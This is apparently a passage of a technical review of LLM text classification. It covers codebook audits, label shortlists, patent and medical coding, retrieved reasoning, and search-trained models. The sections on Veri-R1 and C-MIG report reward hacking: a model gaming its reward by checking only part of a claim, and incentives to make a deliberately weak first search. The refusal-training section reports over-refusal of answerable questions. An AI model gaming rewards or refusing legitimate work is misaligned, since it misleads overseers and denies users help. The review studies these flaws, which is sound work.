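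The language model helped mainly when the neighbours disagreed. On manifesto sentences where all eight neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral-7B only 83.1%, so the model sometimes rejected a correct label. Where the two leading labels had nearly equal support, the vote was right 28.9% of the time and the model 47.6%. A developer could therefore use the neighbours' label when they all agree and call the model only when they are split.

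Retrieving similar cases works less well for rare labels, because most of the neighbours have common labels. The right label appeared among the eight examples for 84% of manifesto sentences, but for only 66% of those in the rarest third of categories and 12% of protest articles labelled "demonstration". Adding similar examples to the definitions lowered the macro-F1 of the larger Llama 3.3 70B on protests from 0.480 to 0.411. Part of the gain on manifestos came from having other sentences of the same document in the pool. Without them, Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483.

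### The definition-swap audit

A correct label doesn't show whether the model applied the definition, since the definition, the label's name and the examples normally all lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues made them conflict by moving every definition to a different label, so that the description of a march might appear under the name "rally". A model that follows the written definitions should then label a march "rally", while one that goes by names or habit will still answer "march".

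They tried ten random rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each dataset, with no examples in the prompt. The table gives Mistral-7B's answers in percent.

| Dataset | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Chose some other label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Violence | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

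Random guessing among the 8, 12 and 49 labels in the codebooks would match the moved definition 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so the model barely followed the new codebook. On violence, two thirds of the answers matched neither version, which suggests that the moved definitions disrupted the model's answers without getting it to apply them. In a smaller test on 200 documents, Llama 3.3 70B followed the moved definition 24.5% of the time on protests and on violence, and never on manifestos.

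Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and repeated the audit. The share of answers that kept the original label rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. The share that followed the definition changed by between −3.9 and +2.0 points and rose reliably in only one case. Ordinary F1 improved every time, so judging by F1 alone would have suggested that fine-tuning only helped.

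The examples influenced the model's answers far more than the definitions did. When the prompt included similar examples and every definition was moved to a different label, Mistral-7B scored between 0.02 and 0.03 against the new codebook while the examples kept their old labels. When the researchers relabelled the examples to match, the score rose to 0.70 on violence, 0.50 on protests and 0.49 on manifestos. A team that revises its codebook but leaves the old labels in its example store should expect the model to keep classifying by the old codebook.

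They also swapped two labels in the examples but left the definitions unchanged. For violence, they swapped "assassination" and "terrorism". Of the reports that Llama 3.3 70B had put under either label, 89% switched to the other when the prompt held only the relabelled examples, and 79% still switched when it also held the correct definitions. For manifestos, they swapped support for welfare and support for environmental protection, and adding the definitions cut the switching from 71% to 9%. The difference is probably that welfare and environmental protection are clearly distinct, whereas an assassination can be an act of terrorism. If so, examples override definitions specifically when the labels are hard to tell apart.

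These results come from open models that were already dated in 2026, and stronger models may follow a codebook more faithfully. The test is also odd, since a careful human coder might balk at being told that "rally" now means a march. It measures whether a model accepts a new pairing of names and meanings, which is a cruder change than a small shift in a category's boundary.

### Two ways to lose the right label

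When a classifier has hundreds of labels, developers usually retrieve a shortlist for the model to choose from. The classifier can then fail because the right label isn't on the shortlist (a retrieval miss) or because the model picks a different label even though the right one is there (a selection miss). Accuracy is the share of inputs whose right label reaches the shortlist, multiplied by the share of those inputs for which the model chooses it.

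A longer shortlist reduces retrieval misses but gives the model more ways to choose wrongly. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, measured both kinds of error on a 351-category product catalogue from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. Their method treats each kind separately.

They first had the language model, Qwen3-32B, classify the training data from a shortlist of ten labels and counted how often it confused each pair of labels. Each label's "confusion partner" is the label the model most often confuses it with, in either direction. At test time, the program adds the partner of every label on the shortlist, which expands it from 10 labels to about 18.

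Then they had a language model write rules for the pairs of labels that account for 75% of the errors. Suppose the classifier often puts long cotton tunics under "Women's Western Wear" when the catalogue puts them under "Women's Ethnic Wear". For each such error, the rule-writing model identifies what in the product's text pointed to the right category. It condenses these notes into one rule, such as "tunics and saris are ethnic wear whatever their cut", and merges it with the rule for the opposite mistake if there is one. Like EXTC's rulebook, the rules come from observed errors, but each covers a single pair of labels. The program adds a rule to the prompt only when both of its labels are on the shortlist.

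| Shortlist | Right label on shortlist | Chosen when present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels | 86.0% | 84.5% | 72.7% |
| 10 labels and rules | 86.0% | 86.9% | 74.7% |
| 10 labels and partners | 98.1% | 78.1% | 76.6% |
| 10 labels, partners and rules | 98.1% | 82.9% | 81.3% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Adding partners almost eliminates retrieval misses but makes selection worse, as expected, because partners are the labels that the model confuses. Adding the rules recovers about three quarters of that loss.

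The next table gives macro-F1 on the catalogue and on two other tasks, sorting research abstracts by field and contract clauses by type. The last row shows RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on the same labelled data.

| Method | Products, 351 labels | Research fields, 134 labels | Contract clauses, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels in the prompt | 65.5 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10 retrieved labels | 66.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
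| 20 retrieved labels | 72.3 | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| 10 labels and partners | 74.2 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
| 10 labels and rules | 68.8 | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| 10 labels, partners and rules | 76.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 81.7 | 80.4 | 78.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 10.0 points, from 66.7 to 76.7, is on products. The gain there is 4.4 points over a plain shortlist of 20 labels, which is about as long as the expanded one. On research fields and clauses, a plain shortlist did worse than listing every label, and the full method beats the complete list by only 1.1 and 1.8 points respectively. A list of about 100 labels fits easily into a prompt, so shortening it mostly adds cases where retrieval leaves out the correct label.

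The form of the rule also mattered. When Gupta and colleagues rewrote the same knowledge as one description per label, the product score was 74.8, hardly better than the 74.2 without rules. A description has to distinguish its label from all the others at once, while a rule for a pair only has to separate the two labels the model is choosing between.

Adding the rules raises the average prompt on products from 1,344 tokens to 7,139 and doubles the response time to 0.88 seconds. The three researchers judged a sample of 50 rules themselves and on average rejected about one in eight as wrong, misleading or useless.

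### Rules written from the label list alone

Confusion rules need thousands of labelled examples, but *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs none. The method gives a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only the list of labels and a task description. The model writes a definition and keywords for each label, and boundary rules for pairs of labels it predicts will be easily confused. A small model then does all the classifying.

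Two searches build the shortlist. One ranks labels by how close their definitions are to the input in meaning, and the other by words that the input shares with the label names and keywords. A label's combined score is

q = 1 / (c + rank by meaning) + λ / (c + rank by words)

where c is a constant that softens the advantage of the top ranks and λ weights the word search. With c = 60 and λ = 1, a label that comes second in both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323, and narrowly beats one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307). The 15 best labels go into the prompt with their definitions. A similar search picks up to five boundary rules, considering only rules whose two labels are both on the shortlist.

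On BANKING77, a set of customer messages to a bank with 77 labels, the accuracies were:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| Definitions of all labels | 73.0 | 65.9 |
| One labelled example per label | 74.8 | 71.6 |
| Similar labelled examples | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| 15 retrieved definitions | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| 15 retrieved definitions and up to 5 rules | 77.5 | 73.4 |

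The full method scores 2.2 and 3.2 points higher than using similar labelled examples, and it needs no labelled messages. But the rules themselves add 5.7 points for the weaker model and only 0.4 for the stronger one, and Qwen3.5-4B scored slightly lower with five randomly picked rules (76.7) than with no rules. The method came first on all four datasets with Qwen3.5-4B and on three of them with Ministral.

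Retrieval misses cause few of the remaining errors. The right label was among the 15 retrieved for 97.2% of the messages, so about 20 of Qwen3.5-4B's 22.5 points of error come from choosing the wrong label when the right one was available. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same messages directly with 86.0% accuracy, at $4.11 per thousand messages. The small model costs $0.06 per thousand plus a one-time $3.40 to write the definitions and rules, so it is cheaper overall after about 840 messages, but it gets about 8.6 more messages in every hundred wrong.

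This result is compatible with the audit. Wu and colleagues' definitions agree with the label names, and a definition that spells out a name helps a small model. The audit covers cases where a definition and its label name conflict, as they do for anyone who uses "market regulation" in a sense that differs from the everyday one.

### Patents, medical codes and issue reports

Retrieval misses become the main problem in larger and more technical schemes. In *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification*, Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) assigned subclasses of the Cooperative Patent Classification, such as H04L for the transmission of digital information, to American patents from 2019. A patent can have several subclasses. For each patent, a search over the official definitions picked 20 subclasses, and the model could choose only among those.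 Micro-F1 in the table pools all label decisions, so common subclasses affect it most.

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-for-Patents, any subclass | 0.592 | 0.208 |
| BERT-for-Patents, 20 retrieved subclasses | 0.449 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, any subclass | 0.455 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 20 retrieved subclasses | 0.358 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with examples, any subclass | 0.525 | 0.320 |
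| Qwen3.5-9B with examples, 20 retrieved subclasses | 0.387 | 0.246 |
| BERT-for-Patents, retrained for rare labels | 0.616 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 0.602 | 0.379 |

BERT-for-Patents, an encoder that Google pre-trained on patents, fell from 0.592 to 0.449 when its answers were restricted to the shortlist. This drop measures retrieval misses, because the restriction left the model unchanged and only ruled out answers that were not on the shortlist. The shortlist must often have lacked subclasses that the encoder had got right. The restriction helped Qwen3.5-9B in one respect, raising its macro-F1 when it was given no examples, presumably because the shortlist included obscure subclasses that it would otherwise have missed.

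Some of the misses probably happen because no patent resembles the label's definition. The third most common subclass in the training data, Y10T, is officially for "technical subjects covered by former US classification". An encoder can learn which patents get that code from the 4,290 examples of it, but a search that compares a patent's abstract with the definition has almost nothing to match.

Medical coding has an even larger label set, with more than 70,000 diagnosis codes in the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into stages and counts the correct codes that remain after each one, using a set of hospital notes called MDACE. GPT-4o first turns the note into short queries, for example changing "CKD stage 3b" to "chronic kidney disease stage 3b". The system then searches down the tree of codes for candidates,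 a second model reranks them, and GPT-4o checks the remaining codes against the note.

| Stage | Codes per note | Share of right codes still present | Share of codes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 467 | 73% | 1% |
| Reranking | 49 | 62% | 11% |
| Final check | 10 | 53% | 48% |

Of every 100 correct codes, the search missed 27, reranking dropped 11 and the final check rejected 9. Most of these losses happened before GPT-4o could consider the codes, the opposite of what happened with the bank messages. Half of the codes that passed the final check were wrong.

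KREL also uses some official coding rules in its final check. For example, the code for anaemia in chronic kidney disease comes with an instruction to code the kidney disease first, and KREL includes this instruction in the check when both codes are candidates. Removing the rules lowered F1 just from 0.51 to 0.49, partly because only 30 of the 541 correct codes depend on them. KREL found 20 of those 30, while the two prompted competitors found six and three.

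Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *LabelMate*, label software issue reports, the bug reports and requests that users file on GitHub. They had Qwen2.5-7B choose either from all 275 labels or only from the labels of the three most similar past reports. The shorter list raised the share of correct labels from 86.65% to 89.84% and cut the prompt from about 1,000 tokens to 370. Adding the text of the three reports lowered the share to 84.19%. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, however, the retrieved cases included their text and helped a great deal.

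That evidence is weaker than the rest, however. A language model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, decided which labels were correct, and one of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 72. The score counts wrong labels but not missing ones, and the model with the shorter menu gave fewer labels per report (1.99 against 2.36). The menu consisted of labels that Qwen2.5-7B had assigned earlier and the same judge had approved, which gives that version an advantage with this judge.

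### Where a fine-tuned encoder still wins

On patents, the encoder outperforms the language model on most kinds of label, including some where one would expect the opposite. Initially, Qwen3.5-9B with examples had the higher macro-F1, 0.320 against the encoder's 0.208, which fits the common belief that language models cope better with rare labels. Emer and colleagues then retrained the encoder with a loss that gives less weight to the many easy decisions that a code does not apply, and showed it patents with rare codes more often. Its macro-F1 nearly doubled to 0.410, higher than both Qwen's score with examples and the fine-tuned language model's.

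They also ran the models, without further training, on 10,000 European patents. All three did poorly on the rarest fifth of subclasses, where the retrained encoder had an F1 of 0.180, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B 0.105 and Qwen3.5-9B with examples 0.045. The encoder's lead was also large in Section Y, whose tags cut across the ordinary fields and mark climate technologies, among others. It scored 0.419 there, the fine-tuned language model 0.278 and the prompted one 0.162.

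The language model did help with the patents the encoder was least sure about. Sending the least certain 5% to the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B raised micro-F1 on those American patents from 0.298 to 0.378, but the score on the whole test set stayed at 0.614. Running the language model on all 10,000 patents took 101 minutes, compared with about one minute for the encoder.

It is unclear whether KREL or an encoder is better at assigning medical codes. On MDACE's own limited list of codes, KREL scored 0.49 and the best encoder 0.48. KREL found more of the right codes but was less precise. On ACI-Bench, a second set of clinical notes, KREL led by 0.70 to 0.43. KREL's lead over prompted models is largest in the comparison over all 70,000 codes, but that comparison includes no encoder.

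The encoder's advantage depends on having enough clean labels. When Gupta and colleagues cut the product catalogue's training data to about three examples per category, RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 81.7 to 31.8, while the partners and rules, rebuilt from the same examples, still gave 70.2. At about 18 examples per category the two were nearly level, at 70.8 and 69.8. When the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, RoBERTa dropped to 61.0 and their method to 72.1. A language model's general knowledge makes up for missing or bad labels. But RoBERTa led by about 20 points on research fields and contract clauses, where it had tens of thousands of clean examples.

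## Can a model retrieve reasoning, or learn to retrieve as it reasons?

Similar cases, definitions and rules show a classifier where one label ends and another begins, but not how to work through a hard case. One remedy is to retrieve stored reasoning, which raises scores on hard maths, but there is very little evidence on classification. Another is to use reinforcement learning to train a model to search while it reasons. In a fact-checking study, the closest test to ordinary classification, this improved a small model's labels on all five sets of claims.

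### Storing reasoning and fetching it again

Arabzadeh and colleagues build their collection in advance and then use it like any other searchable library:

1. A strong model, Gemini-2-thinking, solves about 59,000 practice problems, roughly 90% of them maths, and a program saves its reasoning.
2. The program deletes anything that closely matches a test question, about 1.8% of the data.
3. It cuts each trace into pieces of 512 tokens, or a cheap model rewrites the trace as a procedure of up to seven steps, a layered summary, or a list of likely mistakes and how to catch them.
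4. For a new problem, a similarity search puts the three closest pieces into the prompt as hints.

A full trace averages 1,641 words, and the rewritten versions average 239 to 454. Producing all three versions of the whole collection cost $64.74. For the readmission task, a list of mistakes might include predicting readmission from a suspicion of cancer, with advice to check whether treatment has begun.

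The table shows scores on AIME, the American maths competition, using the problems from 2025 and 2026.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Live web search results | 83.3 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Pages from GitHub | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Mixed collection of 639 million documents | 88.3 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Final solutions only, without the reasoning | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
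| Whole reasoning traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Pieces of reasoning traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Traces rewritten as mistakes to avoid | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Traces rewritten as summaries | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

GPT-5's rise from 86.7 to 91.7 is the least convincing of these gains. The test has 60 problems, so five points is three problems, and pages from GitHub produced the same score. The two weaker models provide stronger evidence for traces, since they did better with pieces of traces than with any ordinary collection. Traces also beat final solutions on AIME, by 1.7 to 11.7 points.

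Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain may have little to do with better reasoning. In the example that Arabzadeh and colleagues print, the model failed a problem eight times out of eight without retrieval because every attempt broke off before reaching an answer. With a list of mistakes in the prompt, it solved the problem seven times out of eight. Hints that help a model finish within its token limit are useful in competition maths, but a classifier rarely reaches that limit.

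Gains were smaller outside maths. Retrieving pieces of traces added 1 to 2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 1 to 3.5 points on programming problems. On programming, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4 with final solutions and 48.0 with traces. Poor traces can also lower scores sharply. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote the reasoning for the same 59,000 problems, retrieving it cut GPT-5's science score from 83.8 to 52.0.

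All three benchmarks involve hard problem-solving, and Arabzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the method works in fields that share few procedures with maths. GPQA-Diamond is the closest to classification because each question has four options, but the options change with every question.

### Reasoning from precedents in content moderation

The closest tests with fixed labels come from content moderation, which sorts posts into categories such as gambling or harmless. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) stores a written rationale with every past case. It labels a new post by retrieving the most similar cases and taking a vote of their labels. The rationales don't affect the vote and are there only so people can audit the decision, so the design doesn't test whether retrieved reasoning improves a label.

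Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) use retrieval to write training data in *CARO*. For each training post, they retrieve the 32 most similar labelled posts and have DeepSeek-R1 reason about its label by comparing it with them. If the model reaches the wrong label, they ask it to reconsider without revealing the right one. They train Qwen2.5-7B on the results, then use DPO to favour reasoning written with access to the retrieved posts. At test time, Qwen writes its own comparison cases instead of retrieving posts.

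The table gives F1 scores on a Chinese dataset with six labels.

| Method | All labels | Biased speech | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 64.3 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 77.1 | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| Similar cases retrieved at test time | 75.5 | 68.0 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning | 80.0 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | 84.2 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
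| CARO | 89.2 | 81.2 | 74.6 |

The abstract reports a gain of 24.9 over the untrained model. The gain over label-only fine-tuning is 5 points, and it is largest where surface cues mislead. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, classed "Every Indian person I know dances upon hearing music" as discriminatory because it mentions a group. Fine-tuning on ordinary reasoning did worse than fine-tuning on labels, as in most of the earlier experiments, so the comparison with precedents seems to matter. But the model fine-tuned on the first version of the comparisons scored only 85.5. Correcting the traces that had ended in a wrong label added 3.3 points, and DPO added 0.4.

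The trained model makes up its precedents, so a moderator who reads its reasoning may find it citing posts that never existed. Wu, Lu and Mou didn't test the obvious alternative of storing the comparisons and retrieving them for new posts.

### Training a model to search

A search-trained model writes reasoning and then a query between special markers. A program pauses the model, runs the query, inserts the retrieved documents and lets the model continue. After a few rounds the model gives its answer. GRPO trains the model as it does for ordinary reasoning, except that the update skips the inserted documents because the model didn't write them. Search-R1, a 2025 system that later researchers use as a baseline, rewards only the final answer.

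He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, examined what such a reward leaves uncorrected. They trained Qwen2.5-3B in this way and tested it on questions that require several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 500 such questions, it got 239 wrong. They sorted the errors by hand:

- **Wrong source (30.2%).** Asked about the founder of Leister Technologies, the model used a document about the founder of Leitz.
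- **Stopped too early (22.1%).** The model found part of what it needed and guessed the rest.
- **Misread evidence (16.4%).** Asked for a Roman's father-in-law, the model found that his wife was a granddaughter of Tiberius and answered "Tiberius".
- **Faulty reasoning from correctly read evidence (25.6%).** The model found that two film directors were born in 1936 and 1923, and concluded that the one born in 1936 was older.
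- **Right reasoning, wrong answer (5.7%).** The model reached the correct conclusion and then wrote down something else.

So in nearly half of the errors, the model already had the evidence it needed. A reward based only on the final answer treats all five kinds of error alike, so a model that finds both birth years but compares them wrongly gets the same score as one that searches for the wrong film.

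To address this, TIRESRAG-R1 adds rewards for gathering enough evidence, for sound reasoning and for correcting a wrong first answer. A second language model judges the evidence and the reasoning. The extra rewards fade near the end of training so that training doesn't favor them at the expense of accuracy. TIRESRAG-R1 reached 52.8% exact-match accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, against 47.6% for Search-R1. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset not used in training, it reached 19.4%, against 16.2%.

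Lucky answers were rare in their analysis. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model lacked sufficient evidence for 141 questions and still got 16 (11%) right. Blind guessing among three equally common labels would get about 47 of 141 right, so rewarding lucky guesses should be a bigger problem for a classifier that searches.

### Searching for evidence with three labels

Fact-checking shows this happening. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models to search a fixed collection up to three times and then label a claim "support", "refute" or "not enough information". The model also has to cite its evidence. Its reward is

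R = 2 × (label correct) × w + (evidence overlap) + (format correct)

The overlap is the number of correctly cited items divided by the number of items that either the model or the human annotators cited. For "support" and "refute", w is 1 if the model cites all the annotators' evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough information", w is always 1.

Suppose a claim rests on two sentences. An attempt with the right label that cites one of them and an irrelevant sentence scores 0 + 1/3 + 1, or 1.33. Another attempt with the right label cites both and the same irrelevant sentence, and scores 2 + 2/3 + 1, or 3.67. A reward based only on the label would give both attempts the same score.

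When the researchers removed w, the Qwen model's rate of citing all the necessary evidence fell sharply after about 60 training steps, even though the separate evidence reward was still in place. The model had found a shortcut, such as choosing "support" after checking only one part of a claim.

The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-3B. The last three datasets were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Correct label, untrained | Correct label, supervised | Correct label, search-trained | Label and evidence correct, untrained | Label and evidence correct, search-trained |
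|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7 | 42.7 | 61.1 | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| FEVER | 62.8 | 62.0 | 69.6 | 19.0 | 49.1 |
| SciFact | 54.4 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 22.8 | 38.8 |
| HoVer, 2 labels | 62.3 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 53.7 |

The model got more labels right on every dataset, though the gain on HoVer is only 1.4 points. GPT-4o without special training still labelled more accurately on four of the five datasets. The supervised model learned from reasoning that GPT-4o wrote, so the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on labels alone.

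The exemption for "not enough information" may also have skewed the model toward that label. The label can earn the full reward without any evidence, so it is the safest guess after a failed search. On SciFact, the trained model got both the label and the evidence right for 90.3% of the claims with insufficient evidence, but for only 11.4% of the supported claims and 14.8% of the refuted ones. He, Qian and colleagues credit the training with making the model more cautious, but the uneven reward is an equally plausible explanation.

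### C-MIG: rewarding each search by what it adds

Veri-R1 needs annotators to mark the evidence for every training claim. *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how much each step of a clinical diagnosis raises the likelihood of the true answer. The model reads a patient's symptoms, searches medical literature up to three times, and briefly summarizes the results of each search. A separate copy of a small model, with fixed parameters, scores the steps.

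The score S is the average log-probability that this frozen model gives to the tokens of the correct diagnosis, a, when it sees a given context:

S(context) = (1/L) Σ_l log p(a_l | context, earlier tokens of a)

L is the number of tokens in the diagnosis. The gain from search k is the rise in S when the documents from search k replace those from the search before:

g_k = S(patient, documents k) − S(patient, documents k−1)

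For a rollout with N searches, the search reward is

R_search = (1/N) Σ_{k=2..N} max( tanh(g_k − g_{k−1}), 0 )

The function tanh keeps each term below 1. The reward is zero if the first search doesn't help or if there is only one search. A summary earns 0.1 if its gain in S over the patient's description alone is at least the median of the positive gains in the batch. A correct format and a correct diagnosis earn 1 point each.

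Here is an invented case with two searches:

| Context | S | Gain | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient only | −4.0 | | |
| Documents from first search | −3.5 | 0.5 | |
| Documents from second search | −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The search reward is tanh(1.0) / 2, or 0.38. If the summary also qualifies and the diagnosis is right, the total is 1 + 1 + 0.38 + 0.1, or 2.48. With a wrong diagnosis the attempt still earns 1.48, so GRPO can favor it over a wrong attempt that found nothing.

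Suppose another attempt goes from −4.0 to −2.0 with its first search and to −1.5 with its second. It ends with better documents, but its search reward is zero because the second search gained 0.5, less than the first search's 2.0. A model could therefore earn more reward by making a weak first search followed by a strong one. The rule that the first search must help limits this incentive but doesn't remove it.

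An example from the training logs shows the advantage over checking for the exact name of the disease. For a man with blood in his stool, the model retrieved a document about testing for hidden bleeding. The document never gave the correct diagnosis, anaemia, but it raised S by 2.97, which means the tokens of the diagnosis became about 19 times as likely on average. However, a document could also raise S just by using words that often go with the disease, whether or not they fit the patient.

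### Results inside and outside the training domain

Miao and colleagues trained on simulated patients with 48 diseases, which is close to a fixed label set. They also tested on three sets of real or exam cases not used in training. Each score below averages exact matches with partial credit for a related disease, and the outside score is the mean of those three sets. IGPO, an earlier method, also rewards gains in likelihood, but it uses the model being trained to do the scoring.

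| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, inside | Qwen2.5-3B, outside | Qwen3-4B, inside | Qwen3-4B, outside | Qwen2.5-7B, inside | Qwen2.5-7B, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 56.0 | 7.5 | 56.7 | 11.7 | 57.1 | 12.1 |
| IGPO | 53.2 | 11.9 | 52.8 | 11.0 | 54.5 | 14.0 |
| C-MIG | 59.9 | 13.0 | 54.7 | 14.1 | 63.0 | 15.2 |

C-MIG leads these methods in every column but one, Qwen3-4B on the familiar diseases, where the plain reward for a right answer did better. Most of the improvement on those diseases doesn't depend on the extra rewards, since Search-R1 raised the 7B model from 4.4 to 57.1 and C-MIG added 5.9 points. Part of Search-R1's gain must come from learning the 48 accepted names. Without this training, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 32.5 inside the domain but had the highest score outside it, 21.8.

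Freezing the scoring model mattered more than its size or medical knowledge. Across all four test sets, the 3B model scored 21.3 when it judged its own searches, 24.7 with a frozen 3B scorer and 25.2 with a frozen 32B one. With a simpler reward, given whenever the retrieved documents contained the name of the disease, the model found the name about as often as with C-MIG but diagnosed less accurately (51.8% against 55.8% at the end of training).

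Miao and colleagues didn't train a version of their model that skips searching, or an ordinary classifier on the same patients. With 48 diseases and about 9,000 training cases, an ordinary classifier could be a strong baseline. The results therefore show how to train a searching model better, but not that a diagnosis classifier should search.

### Med-R³: separate stages for reasoning and searching

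In *Med-R³*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train the same abilities one after another. The first stage rewards reasoning that covers the same medical entities, and the links between them, as reference traces do. It also rewards making at least three searches. The second stage rewards retrieving authoritative documents, such as strong clinical trials, and using them in the reasoning. The last stage rewards only the format and the answer.

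With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 62.8% on familiar test sets and 47.6% on new ones. ReSearch, a general method for training models to search, averaged 55.3% and 43.3% on the same data. Applying all the rewards at once lowered the method's overall average from 56.0% to 53.3%, and leaving out the reasoning stage lowered it to 51.8%. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can't choose useful searches until it can reason about the case.

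Med-R³ and C-MIG have not been compared directly. Their scores aren't comparable because Med-R³ uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same, while C-MIG's strictest measure requires the exact name. Med-R³ depends on larger models for its reference traces, judgements and evidence grades, and any bias in those models can pass into the trained model. C-MIG needs only the correct diagnosis and a small frozen model, which adds 3.4% to each training step. C-MIG is therefore easier to try for a classification team that has labels but no expert reasoning.

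### Ignoring distracting documents

Search often returns documents that look relevant but aren't. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to handle this. They used three versions of each training question: one with the right documents, one with distracting documents mixed in, and one with only distracting documents, for which the correct response is to refuse. Besides rewarding correct answers, they used a ranking model to score how relevant Llama's reasoning was to the question, then subtracted the score of the most relevant document. If the best document scores 6 and the reasoning 7.5, the reward is 1.5. Copying one document gets a reward of about zero, so the model has to combine several.

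The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Test set | Answers | Right documents only | Distractors added | No evidence, should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | yes/no or short | 32.1 → 61.0 | 32.3 → 61.1 | 48.3 → 69.9 |
| BeerQA | short | 59.6 → 75.3 | 54.2 → 67.8 | 68.3 → 95.8 |
| PubMedQA | yes/no/maybe | 46.4 → 46.3 | 36.6 → 50.7 | 72.3 → 96.2 |
| StrategyQA | yes/no | 35.1 → 35.1 | 36.8 → 34.5 | 61.7 → 99.3 |

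Performance did not improve on PubMedQA and StrategyQA, the two sets with only fixed labels, when the model had the right documents, because it had become too willing to refuse. With those documents, it refused 31.6% of PubMedQA questions, up from 10.8%, and 54.6% of StrategyQA questions, up from 9.2%. Rajapakse and de Rijke accept this as a tradeoff for avoiding unsupported answers, and note that StrategyQA often needs steps that its documents don't spell out. A version trained without the relevance reward refused even more.

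The refusal figures need some caution. With distractors, the trained model's reported accuracy on StrategyQA is 34.5% and its wrong-refusal rate is 85.6%. These figures can't both be right for the same set of answerable questions.

The encouraging result for classification is the 14.1-point gain on PubMedQA with distractors. It suggests that training on misleading neighbours could help a classifier that retrieves similar cases. However, the distractors in this experiment are irrelevant documents, whereas a misleading neighbour also has a label that is wrong for the new case.

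### When a classifier would need to search

Question answering usually requires facts that the question doesn't contain, whereas the input to many classification tasks contains everything needed to label it. For example, the clause that decides a contract's label is in the contract, so searching elsewhere can only add distractions. Search is more useful when the label depends on outside material, as in checking a factual claim or finding a flaw in code that calls functions defined in other files.

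The search methods also depend on outside documents that contain the answer. Medical literature explains which symptoms go with which disease, but it does not explain why one hospital's patients are readmitted within a month. For labels like readmission, the useful evidence is past cases, and the reward would have to measure whether the model had compared them soundly. C-MIG's reward could score retrieved cases without any change to its formula, but a similar case with the right label would also raise the likelihood of that label, even if the model had not compared the cases soundly.

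## What happens when false alarms must be rare?

Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents often include a hallucination detector, a classifier that checks whether the documents support the answer. If it wrongly flags a sound answer, the system rewrites the answer while the user waits. A false alarm from a safety filter blocks a legitimate request. Written reasoning tends to make both kinds of classifier more accurate at their default cutoff, but at cutoffs strict enough to keep false alarms rare, it usually makes them miss more unsupported answers and harmful requests.

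### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

An operator can measure a filter's recall at a 1% false positive rate in three steps:

1. Run the filter on messages that people have labelled harmless, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Set the cutoff so that no more than 1% of these messages score above it. With 10,000 harmless messages, the cutoff is the 101st highest score.
3. Run the filter on harmful messages and count the share that score above the cutoff.

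The cutoff therefore depends only on the highest-scoring harmless messages. If a filter gives near-maximum scores to 300 of the 10,000 harmless messages, the cutoff has to be above most of those 300 scores. The filter then misses harmful messages with similar scores, however well it ranks everything else.

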